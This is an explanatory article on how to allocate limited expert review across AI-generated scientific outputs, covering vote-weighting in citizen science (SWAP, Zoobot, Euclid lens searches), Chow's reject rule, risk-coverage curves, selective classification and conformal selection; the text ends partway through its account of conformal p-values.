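# Allocating scarce expert review across AI outputs in scientific discovery

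## Why can experts not check everything, and what does a review policy decide?

Allocating expert review means choosing which of an AI system's outputs a human specialist will examine when there are too many to examine them all. The problem arises wherever software produces scientific claims in bulk, such as labels for galaxies in a sky survey, compounds that might treat a disease, or proofs of mathematical statements. Each output is a candidate, meaning it may or may not be valid. A review policy is a rule for deciding which candidates an expert examines, in what order and how closely. A researcher who reads only the first ten items on a list has a review policy, even if she never wrote it down.

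Much of the thinking about such rules comes from citizen science and machine learning. Citizen-science platforms, which ask volunteers to classify images, had to decide how many people should look at each image. Machine-learning researchers worked on when a model should hand a case to a person instead of answering it, which is called deferral.

### From candidate to use

An AI discovery pipeline has four stages. A system generates candidates, a fast automatic screen discards or ranks them, experts review some of what is left, and somebody then uses the result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, similarly divides the work into ideation, the search for the best candidate, and validation. It argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to generate, while validation stays slow in most fields. *The Need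 for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) depicts this imbalance as a funnel, with models now pouring in hypotheses at the top and specialists still evaluating them by hand at the neck.

In astronomy, Matthew Bailes of Swinburne University of Technology and his team have used AI for about a decade to sort candidate signals from neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. In Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*, Bailes describes getting through 10,000 candidates in a few seconds instead of looking at everything manually. Astronomers can then spend their time on the signals that pass this screen and add the ones they confirm to a catalogue.

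Drug discovery has a much slower third stage, because reviewing a drug candidate means running an experiment. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He got three suggestions from Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which many AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, and chose two more drugs from his own reading of the literature. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the three AI picks blocked fibrosis, while neither of Peltz's showed any benefit. Five drugs are a tiny sample, and the anecdote comes from the company that built the tool. The two successes are also only leads, since a result in cells does not show that a drug will work in patients.

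Automated screening can be unusually strong in mathematics. A system can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a formal proof checker can then verify every step. For mathematics that nobody has yet put into formal language, Google DeepMind built Aletheia, which pairs a proof generator with a verifier that works in ordinary prose and sends flaws back for repair. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof, the best result of any entrant. Mathematicians still have to read the proofs to understand and build on them. Thang Luong, who led the Aletheia work, told Google DeepMind that he expects "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them.

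### How scarce is review?

Journals have the longest records of how much expert attention is available to science. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), a theoretical paper on the economics of peer review, collects the recent figures, most of which originate with the publishers themselves.

Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up from 3.5 million in 2024, according to the annual report of its parent company, RELX. RELX's *Elsevier in Numbers* gives a figure of almost 2.7 million for 2022, so submissions grew by more than half in three years. *Springer Nature’s 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026) reports that the company's submissions rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million in 2025. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, rose 14.3%, from 248,823 in 2024 to 284,486 in 2025. By comparison,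 Achim cites an estimate that scientific publication grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

Growth has since sped up on at least one large platform. Dahl (2026) reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that journals using ScholarOne, a system for handling manuscripts, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a 17% increase the previous year. Dahl runs ScholarOne, so the figures are first-hand, but they overstate the number of distinct papers because a manuscript rejected by one journal is often submitted to another. AI is only part of the cause, though probably a large part. Achim cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers' manuscript output rose by 24% to 89% after they adopted language models, depending on the field and the researcher.

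The supply of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. Reviewers accepted 43% of editors' invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to eight years of ScholarOne data that its owner, Silverchair, published in 2026. The acceptance rate alone overstates the problem, because editors also send far more invitations than they used to. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary of the Silverchair findings, puts the increase in invitations at over 100% and the growth of the reviewer pool at 54%. Where editors once sent 100 invitations and got 43 acceptances, they now send a little over 200 and get perhaps 45. On these rounded figures, the number of agreed reviews has barely changed while submissions have climbed steeply.

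Better targeting of invitations could raise that ceiling somewhat. Editors now need 4.5 invitations on average to secure one review, and Silverchair thinks they are partly asking the wrong people. The methods they use most to find reviewers work worst, while an existing relationship with the reviewer works best. The share of invitations that lead to a completed review was also falling before generative AI. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which it fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. But Achim's model gives a reason to expect that a large increase in weak papers would make this worse, because reviewers in the model offer their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science, and they withdraw some of it when editors send them less promising work.

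Most AI outputs never reach a journal, so journal refereeing is only a proxy for how they are checked. A survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, gives more direct evidence. The scientists surveyed said that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three quarters a week. In the same survey, 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

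The survey covered 637 people recruited through online panels, which may have over-represented heavy AI users, and people are not very good at estimating their own hours. Usage records give a rough check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. A follow-up could be a request for clarification or revision as well as a check, and the chat records don't show checks done at the bench. Still, both sources suggest that checking is a substantial part of working with AI, and Liao and colleagues' result suggests that the burden is greatest where expertise is scarcest.

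An hour of checking also gives much more certainty in some fields than in others. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that scientists in health and the life sciences reported the highest share of saved time going to validation. Checks in those fields are often laboratory experiments. Formal proof is not a general solution because, as Cornelio and colleagues point out, the natural sciences have no agreed axioms to prove things from. Even in purely computational research, a reviewer may lack the materials needed for a check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

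### What 200 reviews can do

Suppose an AI system has labelled 10,000 galaxies and 500 of the labels are wrong. The base rate, the share of candidates that are valid before any screening, is then 95%. An astronomer has time to review 200 labels this month. This is the expert capacity, which can also be counted in hours when some reviews take longer than others. The system settles the other 9,800 labels without a human, so its coverage is 98%. For simplicity, assume that the astronomer spots every error in the labels she reviews.

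If she checks 200 labels at random, about 5% of them will be wrong, so she will find around 10 errors and leave 490. If software instead ranks the labels by how doubtful they look, and half of the top 200 are wrong, she will find 100 errors, ten times as many for the same amount of work. The other 400 errors will still go into the catalogue.

| How she picks the 200 | Errors found | Errors left | Error rate among the 9,800 unreviewed |
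|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 10 | about 490 | 5.0% |
| By a ranking whose top 200 are half wrong | 100 | 400 | 4.1% |
| By a perfect ranking | 200 | 300 | 3.1% |

The last row is a hard limit. Two hundred reviews cannot find more than 200 errors, however good the ranking is. Beyond that, only more review capacity or a better model will help. In the middle row, an astronomer who finds 100 errors in 200 labels learns that the ranking works, but almost nothing about how many errors remain further down the list. The random draw catches few errors, but it does give her a rough estimate of the overall error rate. The estimate is rough because a sample of 200 would usually contain anywhere from 4 to 16 errors.

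Many rankings start from the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 labels given 80% confidence, about 800 should be correct, and if only 600 are, the model is overconfident. Calibration is different from good ranking. If 95% of the 10,000 labels are correct, a model that gave every label 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which 200 to check. A model that overstates its confidence on every label can still rank them correctly from most to least doubtful. The astronomer needs only that ranking to choose her 200 labels, but she needs calibrated confidence to judge whether she can safely leave the rest unchecked.

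Researchers value AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, partly because it gives a confidence estimate for each part of a prediction. Google DeepMind says that providing such estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem.

### Catching errors or finding discoveries

In the galaxy example, most candidates are right and the expert catches the exceptions, but in much of discovery most candidates are wrong and the expert has to find the few that are right. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 compounds, of which 1% would work, and a laboratory can test 200. If the laboratory picks at random, it should expect to find 2 of the 100 that work.

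A screen changes this a great deal. Its false-rejection rate is the share of valid candidates it discards, and its invalid-rejection rate is the share of invalid candidates it discards. (Papers that count "valid" as the positive class call these FNR and TNR, for false-negative and true-negative rate.) If these rates are 20% and 90%, the screen keeps 80 of the 100 good compounds and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones. Of the 1,070 that remain, 7.5% are good, so testing 200 of them at random should find about 15 good ones.

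The same screen would work badly for the galaxies. It would remove 450 of the 500 wrong labels but also 1,900 correct ones, so about four in five of the labels it removed would have been correct. The screen's two rates are the same as before, and only the base rate of wrong labels has changed. Deciding whether to use a screen therefore requires knowing the base rate as well as its two rates.

The two aims also differ in what happens to a candidate that nobody reviews. When the aim is to catch errors, the default is to accept the candidate, and a miss means a wrong label enters the catalogue, where other people may build on it. When the aim is to find rare valid results, the default is to drop the candidate or leave it waiting, and a miss leaves a valid result undiscovered. This second loss is very hard to see, because the 20 good compounds that the screen discarded look exactly like the 8,910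 bad ones.

Discoveries also differ greatly in value, which matters less when reviewers are correcting similar labels. Gamble describes a laboratory choosing from a growing list of plausible ideas, where one may be easy to test but incremental, and another expensive and uncertain but far more valuable if it holds up. Codreanu suggests scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but somebody still has to decide how much each criterion should count.

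A single project can move from one aim to the other. Early on, a drug team screens thousands of compounds that mostly do nothing. Once only a handful remain after several rounds of testing, most of the team's claims about them may well be true, and the reviewer's job is now to look for the false one.

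## How do citizen-science projects decide which items people look at?

Galaxy Zoo began asking volunteers to sort galaxies by shape in 2007. Projects like it have since had to decide millions of times whether to show an image to another volunteer or retire it. The simplest policy is fixed retirement, where every image goes to the same number of volunteers and the most common answer becomes its label.

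### Why a fixed number of votes is wasteful

In Galaxy Zoo's first run, volunteers took some eighteen months to classify about a million galaxies, with a median of 40 people classifying each one (Masters, 2019, *Twelve Years of Galaxy Zoo*). The repetition guards against mistakes and unusual opinions, but easy galaxies don't need 40 votes. Once 21 of 40 volunteers have given the same answer, the other 19 cannot change the majority. Most galaxies reach a stable consensus with far fewer than 40 votes, according to Dickinson, Fortson and colleagues (2019) in *Modeling with the Crowd*.

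Hard galaxies have the opposite problem. If the whole crowd would split evenly on a galaxy, anywhere from 42% to 57% of a sample of 40 votes can easily favour one answer, so the majority label is close to random.

Lowering the quota for every image doesn't help much. In *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) tested smaller quotas on votes from Galaxy Zoo 2, a more detailed successor project. They used only the votes on its first question, whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc. Ten votes per galaxy reproduced fewer than 90% of the project's final labels, and reproducing 95% took 35 votes. An efficient policy therefore has to vary the number of votes by image.

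### SWAP: weighing each vote

Space Warps, another volunteer project, found a way to do this in its search for strong gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or multiple images. In the first search, the team expected a lens in only about 1 of every 5,000 images. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the method, called SWAP (Space Warps Analysis Pipeline).

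SWAP first estimates how accurate each volunteer is. It mixes images with known answers into the queue. Some contain a simulated lens, and others are real images in which experts found no lens. From a volunteer's answers, the software estimates how often she spots a lens and how often she correctly passes over an image without one. It needs both rates because someone who marked every image as a lens would never miss one, but her answers wouldn't help tell which images contain lenses.

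Short records are unreliable, so the software adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each tally. Someone who has spotted 7 of 8 simulated lenses gets a rate of 8 out of 10, or 80%. A newcomer gets 50% on both tallies, and her votes change nothing until she has classified a test image.

After each vote, SWAP updates the probability that the image contains a lens, using Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to follow with odds:

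new odds = old odds × (how often this volunteer gives this answer when there is a lens) ÷ (how often she gives it when there is none)

Suppose an image starts at 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, and three volunteers vote on it.

| Volunteer | Simulated lenses spotted | Empty images passed over | Estimated accuracy (lenses / empty images) | Vote | Effect on the odds | Probability of a lens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
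| First | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 90% / 95% | Lens | × 18 | 0.36% |
| Second | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 80% / 80% | Lens | × 4 | 1.4% |
| Third | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 70% / 90% | No lens | ÷ 3 | 0.48% |

The first volunteer says "lens" for 90% of real lenses and 5% of empty images, so her vote multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18. The third says "no lens" for 30% of lenses and 90% of empty images, so his vote divides the odds by three. A simple majority vote would classify this image as a lens, two to one. SWAP puts the probability at about 0.5%, which is 24 times the starting figure but still very low because lenses are so rare.

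Finally, SWAP applies two thresholds. In the first search, it retired an image when its probability of containing a lens fell below 1 in 10 million and counted it as a candidate when that probability rose above 95%. Starting from 1 in 5,000, six "no lens" votes in a row from people like the second volunteer would retire an image, and four "lens" votes in a row from people like the first would make it a candidate. In practice, an image typically needed around ten votes to reach either threshold.

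By giving some volunteers' answers more weight than others', SWAP found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. A version that weighted all volunteers equally never reached 80%, and in a harder second round it never reached 60%.

The method makes some doubtful assumptions. It treats votes as independent, although volunteers could read each other's comments before voting. If five people like the second volunteer all mistake the same ring-shaped galaxy for a lens, SWAP raises the odds that it is a lens about a thousandfold, even though the five votes effectively reflect one shared mistake. It also assumes that a volunteer is equally accurate on every image, however faint the lens.

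### Test items with known answers

The known-answer images are used to train volunteers as well as score them, because volunteers get instant feedback on each one. Organisers also use them to estimate how many lenses the whole process misses. But the images take up a good deal of volunteers' attention. In the first Space Warps search, they made up two in five of the first images a newcomer saw, and the share never fell below one in ten.

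These test images have to look like all the others, or volunteers will recognise them as tests. They also make lenses seem more common than they are. A newcomer saw about nine simulated lenses in the first 60 images, when real images would probably have contained none. Marshall and colleagues worried that this would make people over-optimistic, so they showed the current frequency of simulated lenses on the screen.

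The difficulty of the test images affects how complete a search appears to be. A later search, *Crowdsourced lens finding with Space Warps* (2020), separated its simulated lenses into easy and hard ones. While 90% of the easy ones ended up with a probability above 50%, only a third of the hard ones made the list of promising candidates. A team that tested only with easy lenses would have thought its search was nearly complete. The first search left out simulated lenses that were likely to be hard to spot, so Marshall and colleagues expected it to find a smaller share of real lenses than of simulated ones.

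### Letting a model retire images

Beck and colleagues also simulated how much faster Galaxy Zoo 2 could have gone with SWAP and a machine-learning model. In this simulation, called Galaxy Zoo Express, they ran the project's old votes through SWAP, mostly in their original order. SWAP alone settled 226,124 galaxies in 92 days of project time, nearly five times as many as the original project. Most galaxies needed between 6 and 15 votes, with a median of 9. When they simulated volunteers with identical accuracy, the median rose to 30.

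They then added a random forest, a fairly simple model that combines many decision trees. They trained it on galaxies that SWAP had already retired, using five measurements of each galaxy's shape. Its accuracy had levelled off by day 12, and from then on it could retire any galaxy that it judged at least 90% likely to be smooth or at least 90% likely to have features. It retired more than 70,000 almost at once. The combined system classified 210,803 galaxies in 32 days, at least eight times the original rate, using between four and five human votes per galaxy. But it found only 94% of the galaxies with features, compared with 99% for SWAP alone.

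These percentages measure agreement with Galaxy Zoo 2's own majority votes, which were sometimes wrong. The random forest found features in 7,060 galaxies that the volunteers had called smooth. The researchers looked at several hundred of these and concluded that most did have features. Many were plain discs without spiral arms, which are easy to mistake for smooth galaxies. So the model was probably somewhat better than its score.

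A later project, Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn, used a model alongside live volunteers (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025, *Galaxy Zoo*). At least 40 people classified each of the first 16,671 images, and the team used their votes to train Zoobot, a deep-learning model that predicts how volunteers would answer. For the next 30,676 images, Zoobot retired a galaxy from the queue if it predicted, with 90% confidence, that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would report features or a disc. This is a kind of abstention threshold, because the model handles the clear cases and people classify the rest. Every week the team retrained Zoobot on the new votes and ran it again on the images still in the queue. This is active learning, in which human answers on the harder cases improve the model.

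| | Suggested by initial tests | Measured in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Images retired early | about 77% | 77.8% |
| Speed-up | about 5 times | 2.4 times by elapsed time, 2.9 times by votes per image |

The elapsed-time figure understates the speed-up because more volunteers took part during the first batch. The average number of votes per image fell from 40 to 14. The tests had predicted the share of early retirements almost exactly but still overstated the speed-up. Images that Zoobot retired early had received an average of only 6 votes each, while the other 22% or so needed the full 40 and took up roughly two-thirds of all votes. Even if Zoobot had retired its share with no votes, those hard images would have limited the reduction in votes to a factor of about 4.5, and hard cases will limit the savings in any system where a model handles the easy ones.

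Zoobot retired 528 images before any volunteer had seen them. It classified 95% of these as smooth, but only a human check could confirm that.

### Sending different items to different people

Zooniverse, the platform that hosts these projects, can also send images to particular groups of people. *Optimizing the Human-Machine Partnership with Zooniverse* (Fortson, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes several such rules. Camera CATalogue, which identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, used to ask five volunteers about every image. Later, if the first two volunteers agreed with a model's prediction, it asked no one else. This cut human effort by 43% without reducing overall accuracy.

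Gravity Spy assigns images to volunteers according to their experience. Volunteers identify bursts of noise in data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, and they move up through levels by accurately classifying images with known answers. Beginners see a few common types of noise that the model recognises easily. At higher levels, volunteers see more types, along with images the model classifies with less confidence. This reserves the most skilled volunteers for the images that need their skill, while the easy images train everyone else.

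Nature-recording platforms review observations in different ways. On iNaturalist, where people post photographs of plants and animals, anyone can suggest an identification. An observation can become "research grade" when at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species. eBird, which collects birdwatchers' sightings, relies more on local expertise. Its software flags a species or count that is unusual for the place and time of year, and a volunteer reviewer for that region decides whether to accept it, sometimes after asking for a photograph or notes.

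eBird's approach saves a lot of expert time, but it is weak against plausible mistakes. If a birdwatcher confuses two common local species, nothing about the record looks unusual. iNaturalist puts ordinary records in front of other people too, although its own software suggests identifications. Two people who both accept the same suggestion will agree without having judged independently.

### Models, volunteers and experts in the Euclid lens searches

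The searches for gravitational lenses with Euclid, a European space telescope, combine most of these ideas. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large search. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of about 2,000 square degrees of sky, roughly thirty times the area of the first.

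| Stage | 2025 search | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored by models | 1.09 million | 68 million |
| Images shown to volunteers | 115,329 | about 300,000 |
| Images graded by experts | 7,362 | about 30,000 |
| Accepted as probable or definite lenses | 497 | 15,072 |

In 2025, five deep-learning models ranked the galaxies. Volunteers saw 78,214 of the most promising ones plus 40,000 chosen at random, with some overlap. Experts then graded 4,712 images taken directly from the top of the models' rankings and 2,650 that the volunteers picked out. About ten astronomers looked at each image.

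The random images served as an audit sample for estimating how many lenses the models missed. They contained 31 probable or definite lenses, which implies about 840 in the whole set. The search had found about 500, or 60%. The volunteers missed far fewer lenses than the models, rejecting only 8 of the 497 that the experts accepted.

By 2026 the shortage of experts was severe. The team thought there were about as many detectable lenses as images its experts could grade, which left almost no room for false alarms. It first ran a trial on 50 square degrees of sky to measure how quickly the share of real lenses fell down each model's ranking. It then sent volunteers every image above the point where that share dropped to 8%, a cut-off set partly by how many images the volunteers could handle. A second round of volunteers graded the images that passed more carefully, and experts saw only the best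 of those.

Each extra stage loses some lenses. Three stages that each keep 80% would together keep only 51%. To limit this, the team let the highest-scoring images skip ahead to the experts, and about 60% of the definite lenses went to the experts directly from the models.

The layers let the experts spend more of their time on likely lenses. About half of the images they graded in 2026 were probable or definite lenses, compared with 7% in 2025. But in its main phase, the search found an estimated 73% of the definite lenses and only 34% of the definite and probable ones together. It lost the most lenses at the last cut before expert grading, which the team had set by how many images the experts could grade. Holloway and colleagues think this cut removed thousands of lenses.

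The 2026 audit sample was larger but less informative. Among 50,000 random images, volunteers identified only one probable lens that the models would have rejected. That rate suggests 1,200 missed lenses among the roughly 60 million objects the models discarded, but given chance alone, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to nearly 7,000. Statistical methods that combine many model labels with a few human ones can make such estimates more precise, but not by much when the human sample contains only one missed lens.

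Future surveys will take more of experts' time. Holloway and colleagues expect the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey of the southern sky to face similar limits. They estimate that more than 200,000 images from Euclid's full survey could need inspection unless the early stages produce almost no false alarms.

### What early retirement can hide

Volunteers made some of Galaxy Zoo's best-known discoveries without being asked to look for them. Masters mentions the "green peas", a class of compact galaxies, and Hanny's Voorwerp, a cloud lit up by a black hole that has since faded, named after the Dutch schoolteacher who noticed it. A model could confidently classify a small round galaxy, such as a green pea, as smooth and retire it from the queue. Zoobot's categories also describe only the galaxy in the middle of an image, so the image could be retired even if there was something strange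 beside that galaxy.

Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn shows how this could happen. Volunteers answered a final question about rare features such as lenses and rings, but Zoobot didn't predict answers to that question. When it retired a galaxy as smooth, later volunteers could no longer report a rare feature there. The team partly addressed this by showing volunteers 22,587 galaxies again that had not received a full set of votes, using a phone app that asked only whether each image contained a lens. This helps find lenses, but not objects that nobody has thought to ask about.

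Simple rules applied before any model runs can also hide objects. The 2025 Euclid search tried to remove stars by discarding every object in the catalogue of Gaia, a satellite that maps stars. This worked well on stars but also removed some bright nearby galaxies that could be lenses. Walmsley and colleagues learned this by comparing their results with a separate search for nearby lenses, and the 2026 search dropped the rule. The models and volunteers could not have exposed the mistake, because the discarded galaxies never reached them. Even the random images came only from objects that the rule had kept.

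A random sample is also a poor way to catch very rare surprises. If a new kind of object appears once in a million images, a sample of 50,000 has about a 95% chance of missing it. Letting people flag anything odd they notice helps more. The Euclid experts could mark a non-lens as "otherwise interesting", and Galaxy Zoo volunteers can discuss strange images on a forum. In the discussion printed with their paper, Dickinson suggests having software group the objects that defy classification, so that astronomers can look at a cluster of similar oddities instead of millions of single ones. But this only works for objects that are still in the queue.

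### What carries over to AI-generated claims

Known-answer items should work well for AI-generated claims. A laboratory could add compounds with known results to the list a chemist reviews, and a mathematics group could mix in proofs with deliberate errors. As with simulated lenses, the hard part is making the test items realistic. Planted errors may be easier to find than the errors a model makes, so a reviewer's score on them could overstate how well she catches the model's errors.

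It also makes sense to give more weight to reviewers with better records, but building those records takes many hours. Reviewing 20 test proofs at three hours each would take 60 hours and leave an estimated 80% success rate uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Finer judgements need even more tests. When Space Warps volunteers grade images on a four-point scale, SWAP has to estimate 16 probabilities for each person instead of two rates. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (2026) notes that a volunteer may have seen only one or a few test images of a given grade. Scientific expertise is also narrow, so a chemist's record on one class of compounds may be a poor guide to her judgement on another, and SWAP's fixed rates would not capture this difference.

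Quick, repeated votes are much harder to reproduce. In the 2025 Euclid search, 61 astronomers made 80,009 annotations, which was feasible because they could grade an image by looking at it. A proof or a drug hypothesis can take hours or days to check, and journal editors already have trouble finding reviewers. SWAP can recover from a bad vote because other votes follow, but if only one person ever reads a claim, no one else can correct that person's mistake.

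SWAP also needs questions with fixed answers. An image either contains a lens or doesn't, even if people find it hard to tell. A scientific hypothesis can be true but already known, true only in mice, or right for the wrong reasons. A reviewer can break a complicated claim into narrower questions, such as whether a cited paper supports a particular sentence. A SWAP-like method could handle some of those, but it wouldn't settle whether the claim as a whole is worth pursuing. When many items stay uncertain after plenty of votes, Dickinson suggests checking whether professionals can label a sample of them consistently. If they can, the question may just need better wording.

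Experts can be wrong even when they agree. After the experts had graded the 2025 Euclid candidates, the team used software to test whether each image fitted a physical model of a lens. The software successfully fitted 374 candidates that had passed visual inspection, but 59 of those fits, roughly one in six, suggested that the object was probably not a lens. Only 7 of the 59 had received the top grade, so the experts' confidence was still informative.

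Astronomers also differ greatly in how readily they call something a definite lens. The 2026 search adjusted for this by comparing each grader with the average of the others, which corrects for unusual optimism or pessimism but not for a mistake that all the graders share. Holloway and colleagues hope to compare graders against lenses that spectroscopy has confirmed or ruled out instead. For an AI-generated hypothesis, the equivalent would usually be an experiment, and experiments are often the scarcest resource.

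## When should a model's output be accepted without review?

A review is worth doing when the harm it might prevent outweighs the effort it takes. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived a rule from this principle for pattern-recognition systems. The rule is still the starting point for selective prediction, which lets a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

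### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs 1 and a wrong label that slips through costs 10. If a label has probability *p* of being wrong, accepting it costs 10*p* on average. Reviewing it costs 1 either way, assuming for now that the expert always gets it right. Review is therefore cheaper when 10*p* is more than 1, or when *p* is above 10%. In general:

review when probability of error > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

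Suppose 900 labels each have a 2% chance of being wrong and another 100 each have a 40% chance. If each review counts as a loss of 1 and each accepted error as a loss of 10, accepting all 1,000 labels lets through about 58 errors, for a loss of about 580. Reviewing them all gives a loss of 1,000. Chow's rule sends only the 100 doubtful labels to review and lets through about 18 errors, for a total loss of about 280.

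The rule works only if the model is calibrated. If the model gave the doubtful labels an 8% chance of being wrong, the rule would accept them all and the cost would go back up to 580.

The same reasoning applies when the default is to drop a candidate. If missing a compound that works is 500 times as bad for the laboratory as spending a test, it should test any compound with more than a 0.2% chance of working.

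People often can't quantify the harm of an error, or can't measure it in the same units as an hour of review. They can instead set the highest error rate they will tolerate and accept as many outputs as possible, or fix the share of outputs to accept and minimise the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy has the same form in both cases as it does when harm and review time can be compared. It accepts outputs whose probability of error is below a threshold, reviews those above it and, if needed, chooses at random for those exactly at the threshold.

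If an astronomer has time to review only 200 of 10,000 labels, that limit determines how many she accepts without review. If the last label she has time for has a 30% chance of being wrong, she is acting as if missing an error were only about as bad as spending the time on three reviews. If she thinks it is as bad as spending the time on ten, she needs more reviewing time.

A review can also cost more when experts are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay that each new case causes for later ones. If a review costs 1 and the delay adds 2, the total is 3 and the cut-off rises from 10% to 30%. The best policy then accepts some outputs that it would send to an expert on a quieter day.

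### The risk-coverage curve

Any confidence cut-off for accepting outputs without review trades errors against workload. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off, where risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong and coverage is the share of outputs accepted. A team can plot risk against coverage by sorting some outputs with known answers from most to least confident, then calculating the risk at each possible cut-off.

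| Model's confidence | Right? | Coverage if we stop here | Risk | The curve (one block is about 5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | yes | 10% | 0% | |
| 97% | yes | 20% | 0% | |
| 95% | yes | 30% | 0% | |
| 92% | no | 40% | 25% | █████ |
| 88% | yes | 50% | 20% | ████ |
| 81% | yes | 60% | 17% | ███ |
| 74% | no | 70% | 29% | ██████ |
| 66% | yes | 80% | 25% | █████ |
| 58% | no | 90% | 33% | ███████ |
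| 51% | no | 100% | 40% | ████████ |

Someone who can tolerate a 20% error rate should accept the top six items and review the other four. Someone who can tolerate no errors can accept only the top three, because the fourth is a wrong answer that the model gave with high confidence. With a perfect ranking, all six correct answers would come first and the risk would stay at zero up to 60% coverage. Both curves end at 40% risk, since ranking makes no difference once everything is accepted.

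Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, called the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Here it is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ranking and 0.40 for a random one. A laboratory that will only work at 90% coverage should look at that part of the curve instead of the average.

### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

Ten items are far too few to choose a real cut-off. The top three were all correct, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if 63% of such answers were wrong. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the one that looks best makes the problem worse, because its result may be due to chance.

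Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with both problems:

1. Collect labelled examples that the model did not train on, and sort them by confidence.
2. Choose a maximum error rate, such as 1%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee will fail, such as 0.1%.
3. Try a cut-off, count the errors among the examples it accepts, and calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
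4. If that rate is below the maximum, try a looser cut-off. If not, try a stricter one.
5. Divide the acceptable chance of failure equally among all the cut-offs tried, so that one lucky result doesn't break the guarantee.

One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a model that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With the maximum error rate set at 1%, the method accepted the model's answers for 79% of new images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the method could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while accepting answers for almost 60% of images, counting an answer as right if the true category was among the model's top five guesses.

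The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but fewer outputs can then be accepted, and sometimes no cut-off reaches the target. When 60% of outputs on ImageNet were accepted, using the model's highest category probability as the confidence score left about 10% of the accepted first guesses wrong. A score based on how much the answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off left more than 20% wrong.

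The guarantee does need labelled examples, which in many sciences take experts a long time to produce. Even for a single cut-off chosen in advance, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 accepted examples with no errors. Labelling that many galaxy images is easy enough, but checking that many proofs at three hours each would take about 900 hours. The new outputs must also come from the same source as the examples, and the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all accepted outputs.

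### Conformal selection

A laboratory choosing compounds to test usually cares about how many of its picks will be inactive. When nearly all compounds are inactive, a model can be right about most of them and still be wrong about most of the few it picks out.

A method that is accurate overall can still be wrong about most of the outputs it is confident in. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with data on about 41,000 compounds screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active. A standard method was correct for about 90% of compounds overall, but about 80% of those it confidently labelled active were inactive. At a required reliability of 99%, more than 35% of the compounds it labelled active were still inactive.

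Their alternative, conformal selection, limits the expected share of false picks directly. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 untested compounds and will accept 20% duds.

The laboratory sets aside a calibration set of 999 compounds that it has already tested and that the model did not train on. The model scores these and the new compounds.

A new compound's p-value is the number of inactive calibration compounds that scored higher, plus one, divided by 1,000 (the size of the calibration set plus one). If three inactive compounds scored higher, the p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.004. A small p-value means that few compounds known to be inactive scored higher than the new one.

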